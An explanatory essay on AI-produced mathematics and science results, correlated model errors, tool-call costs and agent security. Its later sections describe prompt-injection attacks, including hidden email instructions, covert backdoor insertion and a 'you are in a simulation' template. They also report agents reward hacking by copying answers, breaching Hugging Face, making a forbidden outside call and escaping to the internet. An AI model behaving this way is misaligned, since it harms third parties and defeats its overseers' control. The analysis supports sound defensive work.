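Two cases from that winter show how hard it can be to tell whether a solution is new. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, posted a proof of problem 333 that he and Liam Price had obtained from an AI model. He believed it was the first time a language model had solved an Erdős problem by itself before any human had. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper.

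By 4 January, Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others. A second AI system, Aristotle, produced a formal proof. This time nobody found an earlier solution. Tao considered the problem solved "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on a first attempt, but noted that mathematicians had already proved similar results by similar methods. Barreto stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work, apparently by the number theorist Carl Pomerance.

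### Reproducing an argument without knowing it

Google DeepMind ran into the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent called Aletheia the 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia checked its own answers and kept 212 as possible solutions. Mathematicians were able to judge 200 of these, and found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. But 50 of the 63 solved a misread or misstated version of the problem, so only 13 solved the one Erdős had probably meant to ask.

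Of those 13 solutions, Aletheia found five in the literature and derived three others that were already there. The remaining five seemed new, although three solved only part of a problem. The researchers had once counted nine new solutions, but the number fell as they and outside experts found earlier work. They warned that five was an upper limit, and Quanta Magazine later reported four.

Checking whether a solution already existed took longer than checking whether it was correct. The answer to problem 1089 was in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, apparently made without realising that it solved an Erdős problem. The solution to problem 397 was nearly the same as the solution to a question on a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Problem 707, whose solution was found without AI, is an even stranger case because Marshall Hall had published a counterexample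 in 1947, decades before Erdős asked the question.

A failed search is therefore only moderate evidence that a result is new. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a simple solution is already in print, and a search would find it 80% of the time if it were. After an unsuccessful search, the chance that the solution exists is

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4) ≈ 23%

Feng and colleagues also checked Aletheia's logs for signs that it had copied the three solutions it appeared to have derived, and found none. But logs can only show whether the agent looked something up during the task, not whether the model was reproducing an argument from its training data, perhaps from a later paper that used the same idea. The researchers call this risk "subconscious plagiarism" and point out that a formal proof does not reduce it.

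They do not think human mathematicians repeat each other's results this often. In their view, it happens with AI because many of the solved problems are so easy that nobody would have paid attention to a human solution. They expect that people had already found some of the "new" solutions too, but didn't think them worth publishing.

### Later proofs with more original ideas

The case for originality became much stronger in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a 1946 claim about distances between points on a plane. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, so a well-known paper was unlikely to contain a counterexample that nobody had noticed. The model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Nine leading mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper. One of them,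 Tim Gowers, wrote that if a human had submitted it, he would have recommended it for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal.

This result doesn't fit the trade-off Tao described four months earlier, because the AI did much of the work and the result was both difficult and new. The model presumably learned algebraic number theory from human writing, as mathematicians do, and its new contribution was to connect that theory to this problem. Other mathematicians soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

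Other results from 2026 were more modest. In the same month, another DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved nine of 353 open problems by itself. Barreto and Price wrote a paper with Tao and others that settled problem 1196, about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another.

### The enzyme dispute

It is harder to tell whether a result is new when the earlier work is unpublished. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) reported that the company's model Claude had discovered an enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system contains a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The enzyme's gene sits beside a row of repeated DNA sequences that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Nobody yet knows what the new system does.

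About 950 AI agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours and chose 20 reverse transcriptases for closer study, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. A 2021 paper had already identified the enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria, according to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026), but Anthropic claimed to be the first to describe the repeats and a partner gene.

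Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had studied the same systems for four years but hadn't published their findings. They had nicknamed the systems "jumbotrons", after the very large viruses that contain them. His account appears in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Irish Times. Mestre had used Claude for years and shared drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript with it. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, supported part of this account and said that many people in the field knew about the systems.

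Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the system, that it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists couldn't read those transcripts. Even if all of this is true, researchers in the field could already have known about the finding without publishing it.

Mestre says he can't show that Anthropic used his work. He suggests that either his material somehow reached the model in training or, more plausibly in his view, Anthropic's scientists knew more and guided the search more closely than their announcement suggested. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that Anthropic's paper has six authors, four of whom are senior molecular biologists.

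The similarities between the two projects are weak evidence of copying. Both groups analysed data from the same 2022 experiment, which recorded the viral RNA in an infected microbe. But anyone studying these viruses might have chosen that experiment, and Mestre accepts that coincidences happen when researchers in a field do similar work.

He also doubts that the agents could have found the systems so quickly, because the systems' RNA genes are hard to tell from random sequences. An experiment in Anthropic's paper partly addresses this doubt. Infobae reports that the researchers gave seven of their models the relevant DNA and asked for a description. The four most capable models noticed the repeats at least 90% of the time when the DNA was in the prompt. One model's rate fell to 32% when the DNA was in files and the models had analysis tools, partly because the models often didn't read a long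 enough stretch to see two repeats.

The experiment suggests that a capable model can find the repeats once it is given the right DNA. It doesn't show how the agents chose that DNA out of so much other material. Anthropic's scientists had given the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases, but hadn't described their exact prompts when the New York Times reported on the dispute, so it was unclear how far the scientists had guided the search. To test Mestre's first explanation, someone could repeat the search with a model whose training ended before he shared his work. If that model found the same system, Anthropic's agents wouldn't have needed his drafts. A failure would prove less, because an older model might be less capable.

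### Credit

Wouter van Doorn, a frequent contributor to Bloom's website, told Quanta Magazine that AI deserves most of the credit for many of his recent papers, because the ideas weren't his. OpenAI's paper on the unit distance problem listed "OpenAI" as its only author. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, think people should always write mathematics papers, even when an AI system produced a correct proof, because an author has to take responsibility for mistakes and for properly crediting earlier work.

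Someone who only wants to use a theorem may not care who gets the credit, but without a reference to the earlier paper they may miss a more general result or a simpler proof. Feng and colleagues point out that estimates of the time AI saves mathematicians should subtract the hours experts spend looking for uncredited sources.

Suspicion about credit can also change how scientists work, even if nobody proves that a company copied anything. Mestre is moving his projects away from Claude and, in elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, urges other scientists to look for alternatives to company-owned models. Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate to share unpublished results with such tools. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had faced similar suspicions over its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, because a mathematician working on it had been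 using the company's AI.

### What agreement between two sources is worth

The origin of a finding also affects how strongly it supports other findings. If Anthropic's agents found the repeats without Mestre's influence, two groups reached the same conclusion separately, and each finding makes the other more credible. If his drafts guided the agents, the second finding adds much less support. And since both groups relied on the same 2022 experiment, a fault in its data could have misled both even if neither copied the other.

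Suppose a doctor asks two AI systems whether an X-ray shows a fracture. Before the doctor asks, yes and no are equally likely, and each system is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They therefore agree in 68% of cases, and when they do, the chance that they are right is

0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 94%

Now suppose the second system sends the X-ray to the first and repeats its answer, without the doctor's knowledge. The two always agree, but their answer is still right only 80% of the time. The doctor sees two systems report a fracture in both situations, but she should be much less confident in this one. The second system is as accurate as before, but its answer no longer gives her any independent evidence.

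A system may also copy only some of the time, for instance when it finds the other's answer online:

| How often the second system copies the first | Chance that an answer they agree on is right |
|---|---|
| Never | 94% |
| A quarter of the time | 89% |
| Half the time | 86% |
| Three quarters of the time | 83% |
| Always | 80% |

The doctor can protect herself by asking each system separately and checking which sources and other models it used. She can show one system's reasoning to the other afterwards, since a reviewer may notice a mistake it would have missed by working from scratch. But agreement at that stage is weaker evidence, because the reviewer may have been persuaded. GPT-5-chat would be a poor reviewer, because it gave up many correct answers when another copy of itself argued against them.

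### Forecasters who have seen the crowd's forecast

Copying is harder to notice when an AI system blends someone else's answer with its own. Suppose a crowd of people forecasts attendance at a festival, with a typical error of 100 people. An AI system's own forecasts have a typical error of 200. The two kinds of error are independent and neither is biased upwards or downwards. If the AI sees the crowd's forecast and reports a number that is 80% the crowd's and 20% its own, its typical error is

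√((0.8 × 100)² + (0.2 × 200)²) ≈ 89

The AI now appears to be a better forecaster than the crowd, although its own forecasts are only half as accurate as the crowd's. Its 20% contribution helps because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. But someone who took the score as evidence of the AI's own ability would expect far too much of it on a question with no crowd forecast.

An organiser who didn't know about the blending might also average the AI's forecast with the crowd's, hoping to combine two independent views. Because this would count the crowd's view twice, the result would be 90% the crowd's forecast and 10% the AI's own, with a typical error of about 92, slightly worse than the AI's blended forecast alone.

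A tester can avoid this confusion by running the AI with and without the crowd's forecast, much as she would measure a tool gap.

### Errors that different models share

Two language models can make the same mistakes without any contact, since they may have learned from the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models share mistakes, using results from two public collections of multiple-choice tests. In the first, which covered 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In the second, which covered 349 models and mostly had ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

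Models from the same company made more similar errors, but choosing models from different companies didn't guarantee independent errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and design.

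Random choice is a fairly low baseline. A well-written wrong option is meant to be tempting, so people who had never met would often choose the same one. If a test's answer key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer also count as sharing an error. The models are now old, and the study doesn't show how often newer ones share errors on open-ended questions. But the link with accuracy gives little reason to expect better models to be more independent.

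A user who relies on agreement between models needs to know both how often their wrong answers match and how often they fail on the same questions. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their errors are independent and their wrong choices random, an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. Now suppose that both fail on 12% of the questions instead of 4%, and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. They are both right on 72% of questions and share a wrong answer on 7.2%, so an agreed answer is right

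0.72 / (0.72 + 0.072) ≈ 91%

of the time. The chance that the agreed answer is wrong has risen from 2% to 9%, although neither model has become less accurate.

Shared errors also distort test scores when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues replaced the official answer key with a strong model's answers. This inflated the measured accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the grader, because the grader accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also marked down better models when they correctly answered questions it had got wrong.

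In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues had each firm interview the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview at all. If the rankings had been random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of this difference is reasonable, since several firms may correctly judge the same applicant unsuitable. But an applicant whom one model underrates is less likely to be assessed fairly elsewhere than the number of firms suggests.

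Someone checking a result may therefore learn more from using a different method than from asking another language model. In the altered AIME problem, a second model might also write a program that stops at base 1,000 and get the same wrong answer, 565. Factoring 2,702 would expose the mistake regardless of who did it.

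## The cost of reaching the same answer by different routes

A model that solves the altered AIME problem by testing 10,000 bases in writing uses about $2 of tokens, at $10 per million. Factoring 2,702 or writing a short program can give the same answer for less than a cent.

### What an answer can cost

Users pay for the tokens a model reads and writes, and often pay a fee for each search or each answer from another model. They also have to wait. Other people bear some of the cost, because every search or page visit uses a server they run.

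Counting tokens or calls can give a poor estimate of the computing involved. Su, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, explain why. A model reads its input in parallel but writes one token at a time. For each new token, the computer has to load stored intermediate results for all the text so far. When the model pauses for a tool, the server may discard these results, and it then has to process the whole text again. If this happens at every pause, each turn costs

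L + γ · L · D

Here L is the length of the text when the model starts writing, D is the number of tokens it writes, and γ depends on the model and the hardware. The unit is the cost of reading one token. Suppose γ is 0.002, about the value for the open model GLM-4.5-Air, and the question is 1,000 tokens long:

- If the model writes 2,000 tokens of working, the cost is 1,000 + 4,000 = 5,000.
- If it writes a 100-token program, reads a 50-token result and writes a 100-token answer, the two turns cost 1,200 + 1,380 = 2,580.
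- If it writes a 100-token search query, reads a 10,000-token web page and writes a 100-token answer, they cost 1,200 + 13,320 = 14,520.

The program scores about half as high as the written working on this measure, and the search scores nearly three times as high. In a test with 256 simultaneous requests, the measure had a correlation of 0.93 with the time the model took to generate its text, compared with −0.38 for the number of tokens it wrote. The measure excludes fees and the tool's running time.

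A model can also waste computation on its own reasoning. Su and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen3-235B, one of which reasons at length before it answers. On factual questions with web search, that version made fewer calls (1.8 per question versus 2.3), but it used about 2.9 times as much computation and got 81.7% right instead of 85.1%. (The paper's text gives 4.2 times, but its averages work out to 2.9.) On the 2025 AIME, where both versions had Python, the longer reasoning raised accuracy from 63.3% to 80.0% using 1.8 times the computation.

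### When a call pays

Suppose a model's own reasoning gives the right answer 70% of the time and costs $0.02 per question. An external call gives the right answer 95% of the time and costs $0.10. If a right answer is worth V dollars and a wrong one is worth nothing, the call is the better choice when

0.95V − 0.10 > 0.70V − 0.02

which means that V is more than 0.08/0.25, or $0.32. In general, a call pays when a right answer is worth more than the extra cost divided by the increase in the chance of success. If a right answer is worth $0.20, own reasoning gains 12 cents per question on average and the call gains 9. If it is worth $1, own reasoning gains 68 cents and the call gains 85.

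If wrong answers do damage, the user should add the cost of that damage to V. An answer worth a few cents can justify the call if a mistake would cost $5 to fix.

If answers can be checked cheaply and reliably, the model can try the question itself and make the call only when its answer fails the check. This costs 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.10 = $0.05 on average, half as much as calling every time. It also succeeds at least 95% of the time, because it fails only on questions where both routes fail.

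The 70% figure is an average over many questions. Suppose the model gets the same 70% of them right every time and the other 30% wrong. Then a call on a question from the first group is wasted, however much the answer is worth. A model that could tell the two groups apart would skip most of its calls without losing accuracy.

### Needless calls

An outcome-based reward gives a model no reason to save calls, and GRPO reinforces even the pointless searches in a correct attempt.

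*Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect in Qwen3-4B, a small model trained to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The reward depended only on the answer's correctness and format. Over 300 training steps, the number of searches per batch rose from about 320 to over 370.

The researchers also followed questions that the model had answered correctly with zero, one or two searches early in training. Later, it searched more on all three groups, and misleading search results turned some of its right answers into wrong ones. Part of the increase in searches may be statistical, because attempts chosen for having few searches tend to be followed by attempts with more. The rise in total searches isn't affected by this selection, but some of the extra searches may have been useful.

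Their remedy, AKBE, gives better evidence that many of the searches were unnecessary. For each training question, the model makes 16 attempts with search and eight without. If it succeeds only with search, training adds a small push towards the correct attempt with the fewest searches. If it succeeds without search, training pushes it towards a correct attempt made without search. If every attempt fails, training adds no push.

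Chen and colleagues compared this with ordinary training and with OTC-PO, an earlier method that reduces the reward for needless calls:

| Training | Searches per multi-step question | Accuracy | Searches per single-step question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 3.16 | 45.4% | 1.41 | 55.0% |
| Charge for searches (OTC-PO) | 2.06 | 41.3% | 1.02 | 54.9% |
| Push towards fewer searches (AKBE) | 2.60 | 46.8% | 1.16 | 55.9% |

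AKBE cut searches by about 18% on both kinds of question without reducing accuracy, so the model hadn't needed all of them. Each training step was 15% faster on average, despite the extra attempts, because attempts without search are quick. The improvement in accuracy is less certain, because more than a third of the reported average gain of 1.85 points over seven benchmarks comes from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions.

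AKBE treats a question as one the model can answer alone if at least one of eight attempts without search succeeds. About 17% of these questions had exactly one success. If the model could answer such a question correctly 95% of the time with search, a search at the prices in the example above would be worth its price whenever a right answer was worth more than about 10 cents. Training the model not to search on such questions could be a mistake, although the training discourages it only weakly.

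Su and colleagues looked for waste in trained models. Qwen3-235B-Instruct wrote an answer before it called Python in 81% of its attempts at one set of maths problems. These attempts took 1.77 times as much computation as the others. Python returned an error or nothing in 33% of Qwen2.5-72B's attempts at AIME problems, sometimes because the program never printed its result. Those attempts took 2.15 times as much computation.

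These figures come from the models and tasks where each habit was most obvious, so they don't show how common it is elsewhere. A call made to confirm an answer may also be useful, since it can catch a mistake. The instructions could explain some of these calls too, as a sample prompt from another of the study's tests requires the model to verify all calculations with Python. Because the study tested only finished models, it can't show that outcome-based reward caused the habit.

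### Charging for calls

The obvious remedy is to subtract something from the reward for each call. Chen and colleagues say that OTC-PO, which works roughly this way, severely reduced accuracy on multi-step questions. It saved 1.10 searches per question but lost 4.1 percentage points of accuracy, so it makes sense if a right answer is worth less than about 27 searches (1.10/0.041), or 27 cents if a search costs one cent. On single-step questions, it saved 0.39 searches and lost less than a tenth of a point, which would be a good trade for most users. In the AdaTIR study, a penalty on easier problems nearly eliminated Python calls, with a similarly small effect on accuracy.

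Dixit, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *ARCHER*, charge only for calls that a reference solution doesn't need. They trained small models to solve maths problems with a calculator. If the reference solution doesn't use the calculator, the tool part of the reward is

R = 1 − 0.2u

where u is 1 if the model uses the calculator at least once and 0 if it doesn't. The total reward gives this part a weight of 1.0 and a right answer a weight of 2.0. With everything else equal, a right answer therefore earns 3.0 without the calculator and 2.8 with it. Using the calculator still pays if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 0.2/2.0, or 10 percentage points. The charge is flat, so ten calls cost the same as one.

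This penalty rarely applies. Only 326 of the 7,473 training problems, or 4.4%, had no calculator steps marked in their reference solutions. For most of the others, the formula rewards calculator use. A model earns 0 for this part if it makes no calls and 1 if all its calls run correctly. One of the paper's examples of a calculator step is 48 ÷ 6, which many models could do without help. A model that does such a calculation itself loses 1.0, half the reward for a right answer. The formula also doesn't check whether the model's calculator calls are relevant, although a separate, weaker part of the reward compares the model's operations with the reference solution.

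Removing the entire tool-use part of the reward lowered one model's accuracy on GSM8K from 86.0% to 81.7%. Rewarding calculator use may therefore help small models, but Dixit and colleagues didn't test the penalty for needless calls separately.

### A model that stopped using its tool

A badly designed penalty on tool calls can also eliminate useful ones. ScienceOne AI's *S1-VL* (2026) describes a vision-language model that can run Python code to crop or enlarge an image. In the first version of its reward, correctness was worth 0.5, consistency 0.3 and efficient tool use 0.2. The model got the full efficiency score for making zero or one call and a lower score for making more. During training, it stopped using the tool entirely.

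The first call seemed to carry no penalty, but it could lower the model's reward. When the model cropped a picture, a judge checked whether the crop showed enough to answer the question, and a poor crop lowered the consistency score. If the judge's check makes up half of that score, as it does in the final version, a right answer with sound reasoning and no call earns 1.0, while the same answer after a useless crop earns 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.85. Direct answers were more reliable early in training, so the model learned to avoid cropping. After it stopped, it produced no more successful crops to learn from.

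ScienceOne AI changed the reward for tool use so that making no calls earns nothing, one call earns 0.2, and the total falls gradually with each further call. The model no longer abandoned its tool, and its accuracy on a test with high-resolution pictures rose from 86.4% before this stage of training to 91.4% after it. But even eight calls earn 0.1 more than none, so the model can still earn reward by cropping pictures when it doesn't need to.

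The developers tried to prevent needless calls through the training examples instead. Where cropping or enlarging had added little, they removed those steps and kept the written reasoning. An earlier version of the model classified galaxies with 42.5% accuracy with this filtering and 34.7% without it. *S1-VL* attributes the lower accuracy partly to needless calls that interrupted otherwise sound reasoning.

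### Fixed budgets and repeated attempts

The cost of a solution should also include the failed attempts. Lin and Xu's 256 attempts per problem show what a model can solve given many tries, but a user who pays for one attempt per problem will usually get far fewer correct answers.

Suppose a system tries ten open problems at $50 per attempt. It has a 10% chance of solving five of them on each attempt and no chance of solving the other five. With one attempt per problem, it solves 0.5 problems on average for $500, or $1,000 per solution. With up to 20 attempts per problem, stopping when a proof passes a check, it solves about 4.4 problems for $7,200, or roughly $1,640 per solution. The average cost rises because the system keeps spending money on the five problems it can't solve.

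Both results describe the same system. Someone with $500 to spend needs the first, and someone who wants to know whether the system can solve the problems at all needs the second. Comparing one system's result on a fixed budget with another's best result over many attempts would be unfair, and could make an expensive route look better than a cheap one that had fewer tries.

### Setting the price

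A developer who knows the value of a right answer and the cost of a call can build both into the reward. If a right answer is worth $1, the reward for each attempt can be 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the attempt's cost in dollars. At the earlier prices, that cost is $0.02 when the model does its own reasoning and $0.10 when it makes a call. A model trained this way should learn to make the call when doing so raises the chance of a right answer by more than 8 percentage points.

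GRPO can distort these prices, as it did with Lin and Xu's small bonus for early code. When every attempt at a question is right, it can penalize a call that wasted eight cents as heavily as a wrong answer. Subtracting the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation would keep the penalty in proportion.

The price should also cover costs that don't appear on the user's bill, such as delay, the load on other people's websites and the security risk of each call. Some of these are hard to estimate, but a rough price is better than a rule that every model must do its own reasoning or always use a tool. If the cost of the call in the example fell from $0.10 to $0.03, the call would be worthwhile for any answer worth more than 4 cents, down from 32 cents. A developer could update the price, while a fixed rule would keep users on the more expensive route.

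## Security risks of external calls

The security risk of an external call depends little on whether the answer is right. Suppose a bank's AI agent searches the web for the euro-dollar exchange rate, finds the correct rate and converts a sum correctly. The search may still have revealed a client's plans or returned text that changed what the agent did next.

### What a call exposes

In an external call, the agent sends out a question, often with some context. A search for "euro dollar rate" reveals almost nothing, but adding the names of the client and the company the client plans to buy discloses a confidential deal.

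The program that runs the agent adds whatever an external call returns to the text the model processes next. The user's instructions are in the same text, and nothing guarantees that the model will treat only those as instructions. Several companies are also involved in the call, including the search provider, the network operator and the suppliers of the tool's software, and each may be able to see, keep or change part of the exchange.

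A call can also affect people who have nothing to do with the task. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

### Leaks, hidden instructions and suppliers

*Data leakage* is the release of information to someone who shouldn't have it. The bank could prevent it here by downloading a copy of the full exchange rate table each morning and letting the agent search that copy. The supplier would then learn only that the bank wanted exchange rates.

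In a *prompt injection* attack, someone hides an instruction in content that an agent will process during a task. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages to a certain address. If the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent may follow them. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without knowing who uses an agent. A simple defence is to let the agent read email but not send it. The hidden text could still distort the summary, but it couldn't make the agent forward anything.

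An agent may be tricked into doing something harmful without the user seeing anything wrong in its answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which attackers usually had to keep any sign of the harmful action out of the agent's final response. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a bug might be tricked into also adding a backdoor, and a user who checked only whether the bug was gone could accept the work. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

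An agent also depends on the suppliers of its tools. Suppose the bank's currency converter uses a free software package, and an attacker takes over the maintainer's account and publishes a version that records every transaction. The bank can protect itself by *pinning* the package, which means installing only a version it has reviewed.

A pinned version may contain flaws that a newer one fixes, but updating promptly doesn't always help. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed a flaw in Brotli, a common data-compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on affected systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version at the time. Someone who installed every release on the day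 it appeared would still have had the flaw.

### How small risks add up

If each call has a 0.1% chance of compromising the agent, and the calls are independent, the chance of at least one compromise in 500 calls is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

To keep the total risk below 1%, the bank would need to reduce the risk per call to about 1 in 50,000.

Real calls are not independent. Suppose all 500 go to one supplier, which has a 0.1% chance of being under an attacker's control. There is then a 0.1% chance that all 500 calls are compromised, and otherwise none are. The average number of compromised calls is 0.5, the same as if each call independently had a 0.1% chance of being compromised. If a thousand banks use the same supplier, they also fail together.

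VentureBeat reports that a single attack attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, working through a graphical interface without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, they would have reached that level after about eight tries and almost 100% after 200. The attack therefore probably worked almost immediately in some situations and hardly ever in others.

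Attacks that work on one model often work on others too. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. One template, in which the agent was told that it was in a simulation, worked with minor changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Because models can share security weaknesses, just as they share wrong answers, a second model may miss an attack that fooled the first.

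Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack. Zorz also warns that a large collection of attacks may look varied but contain the same attack many times.

### Attacks on current agents

In its September 2026 safety report on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic measured how well its newer models resist prompt injection. The attacks came from Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it on the newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The defence was *probes*, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag text that looks like an injected instruction.

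The results below are for a stronger version of Shade, against models that reasoned before they answered:

| Model | Successful attempts without probes | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios with at least one success, without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
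| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

The probes stopped more than three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. But with 200 attempts, Shade still succeeded at least once in nearly every scenario.

These rates are for whole systems. A cybersecurity filter sent about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack in the test without probes came through Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The filter may have sent the more dangerous requests to Opus 4.8, so the two models' results aren't directly comparable. But a user who relied on Fable 5.1's own resistance to attacks would often have been using Opus 4.8 instead.

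Real attackers would probably succeed less often, because they don't usually know the exact task in advance or get 200 attempts without anyone noticing. Against a fixed collection of 1,804 known attacks, Fable 5.1 had a failure rate of 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts, even without probes. That collection may be too easy, since a determined attacker would look for new attacks. The true risk to users is probably between the rates measured in the two tests.

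The risk also depends on how often an agent encounters an attack. Suppose one web page in 1,000 contains an attack as effective as Shade's. At Fable 5.1's rates, and if the visits are independent, the chance of at least one successful attack in 500 page visits is about 25% without probes and 6% with them.

A second layer of defence can block dangerous actions after the model has read the text. In a browser test, attacks succeeded at least once in 10 of 110 scenarios against Fable 5.1 without safeguards, but in none when Anthropic used both layers. This is good evidence that the layers help, although zero in 110 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.7%. The attacks were also developed against an older model, so newer attacks might succeed more often.

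In July, Opus 5 had a similar perfect result in the browser with both layers, which The Decoder covered optimistically in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The article also notes OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Opus 5's results against the stronger version of Shade are a reason for caution, although they come from coding tasks and a weaker set of safeguards.

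Gray Swan has since published a comparison of models from several companies. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the share of cases in which an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The security risk therefore depends heavily on the model, even when every model makes the same call and returns the same answer.

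### A forbidden call during training

An agent can also misuse a channel without an attacker. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run queried an outside chatbot that OpenAI had not permitted it to access. OpenAI stopped the run and decided not to resume training that model, "even though the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour", according to its report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

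In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI then investigated its training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in one earlier training run, agents had sometimes earned rewards for using methods that OpenAI didn't intend. One agent that had to recreate a program gained access to the original, copied the answer and received full credit. An outcome-based reward can therefore teach a model to break into systems as well as to copy.

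Penalising forbidden calls is better, but the penalty comes after the call. Suppose a model makes a forbidden call in one of every 10,000 attempts, and the penalty gradually halves that rate over a run of a million attempts. The model will still make between 50 and 100 forbidden calls, and the outside service will receive the questions sent in them. Blocking the channel can prevent all these calls, provided the block has no gaps.

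OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models while it looked for such gaps. It had its agents try to escape, and they found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and misconfigured services that let them reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says it fixed these problems, and it resumed training on 1 October without internet access.

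Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported further weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times. By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still held that the most advanced models should train without live internet access, and that isolation alone was not enough to contain them.

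### Safer tools

Many tools carry little of this risk. A calculator on the bank's own computer sends no data out and returns only a number. If the bank keeps the calculator's software at a fixed version and blocks its network access, an attacker has very few ways to use it.

Avoiding a calculator can be riskier than using one. If a model makes a mistake in 0.1% of its own multiplications, independently each time, it has a 39% chance of at least one mistake in 500. A calculator would prevent nearly all of these mistakes. A model without tools is still vulnerable to prompt injection, because the user may give it a document that contains hidden instructions, but following them can do little more than produce a bad answer.

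Read-only access is safer than permission to change things, but it isn't always private. An agent that can only read web pages still has to request them, and a request can contain confidential information. An agent that can only read the bank's stored table doesn't pose this risk, because it sends nothing out.

The bank's exposure therefore depends on the channel the agent uses and on what it has permission to do:

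| How the agent gets the rate | What could leave the bank | What a hostile source could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a stored table on the bank's own computer | Nothing | A wrong rate |
| Searches the live web, without access to client files | The query | A wrong rate or further searches |
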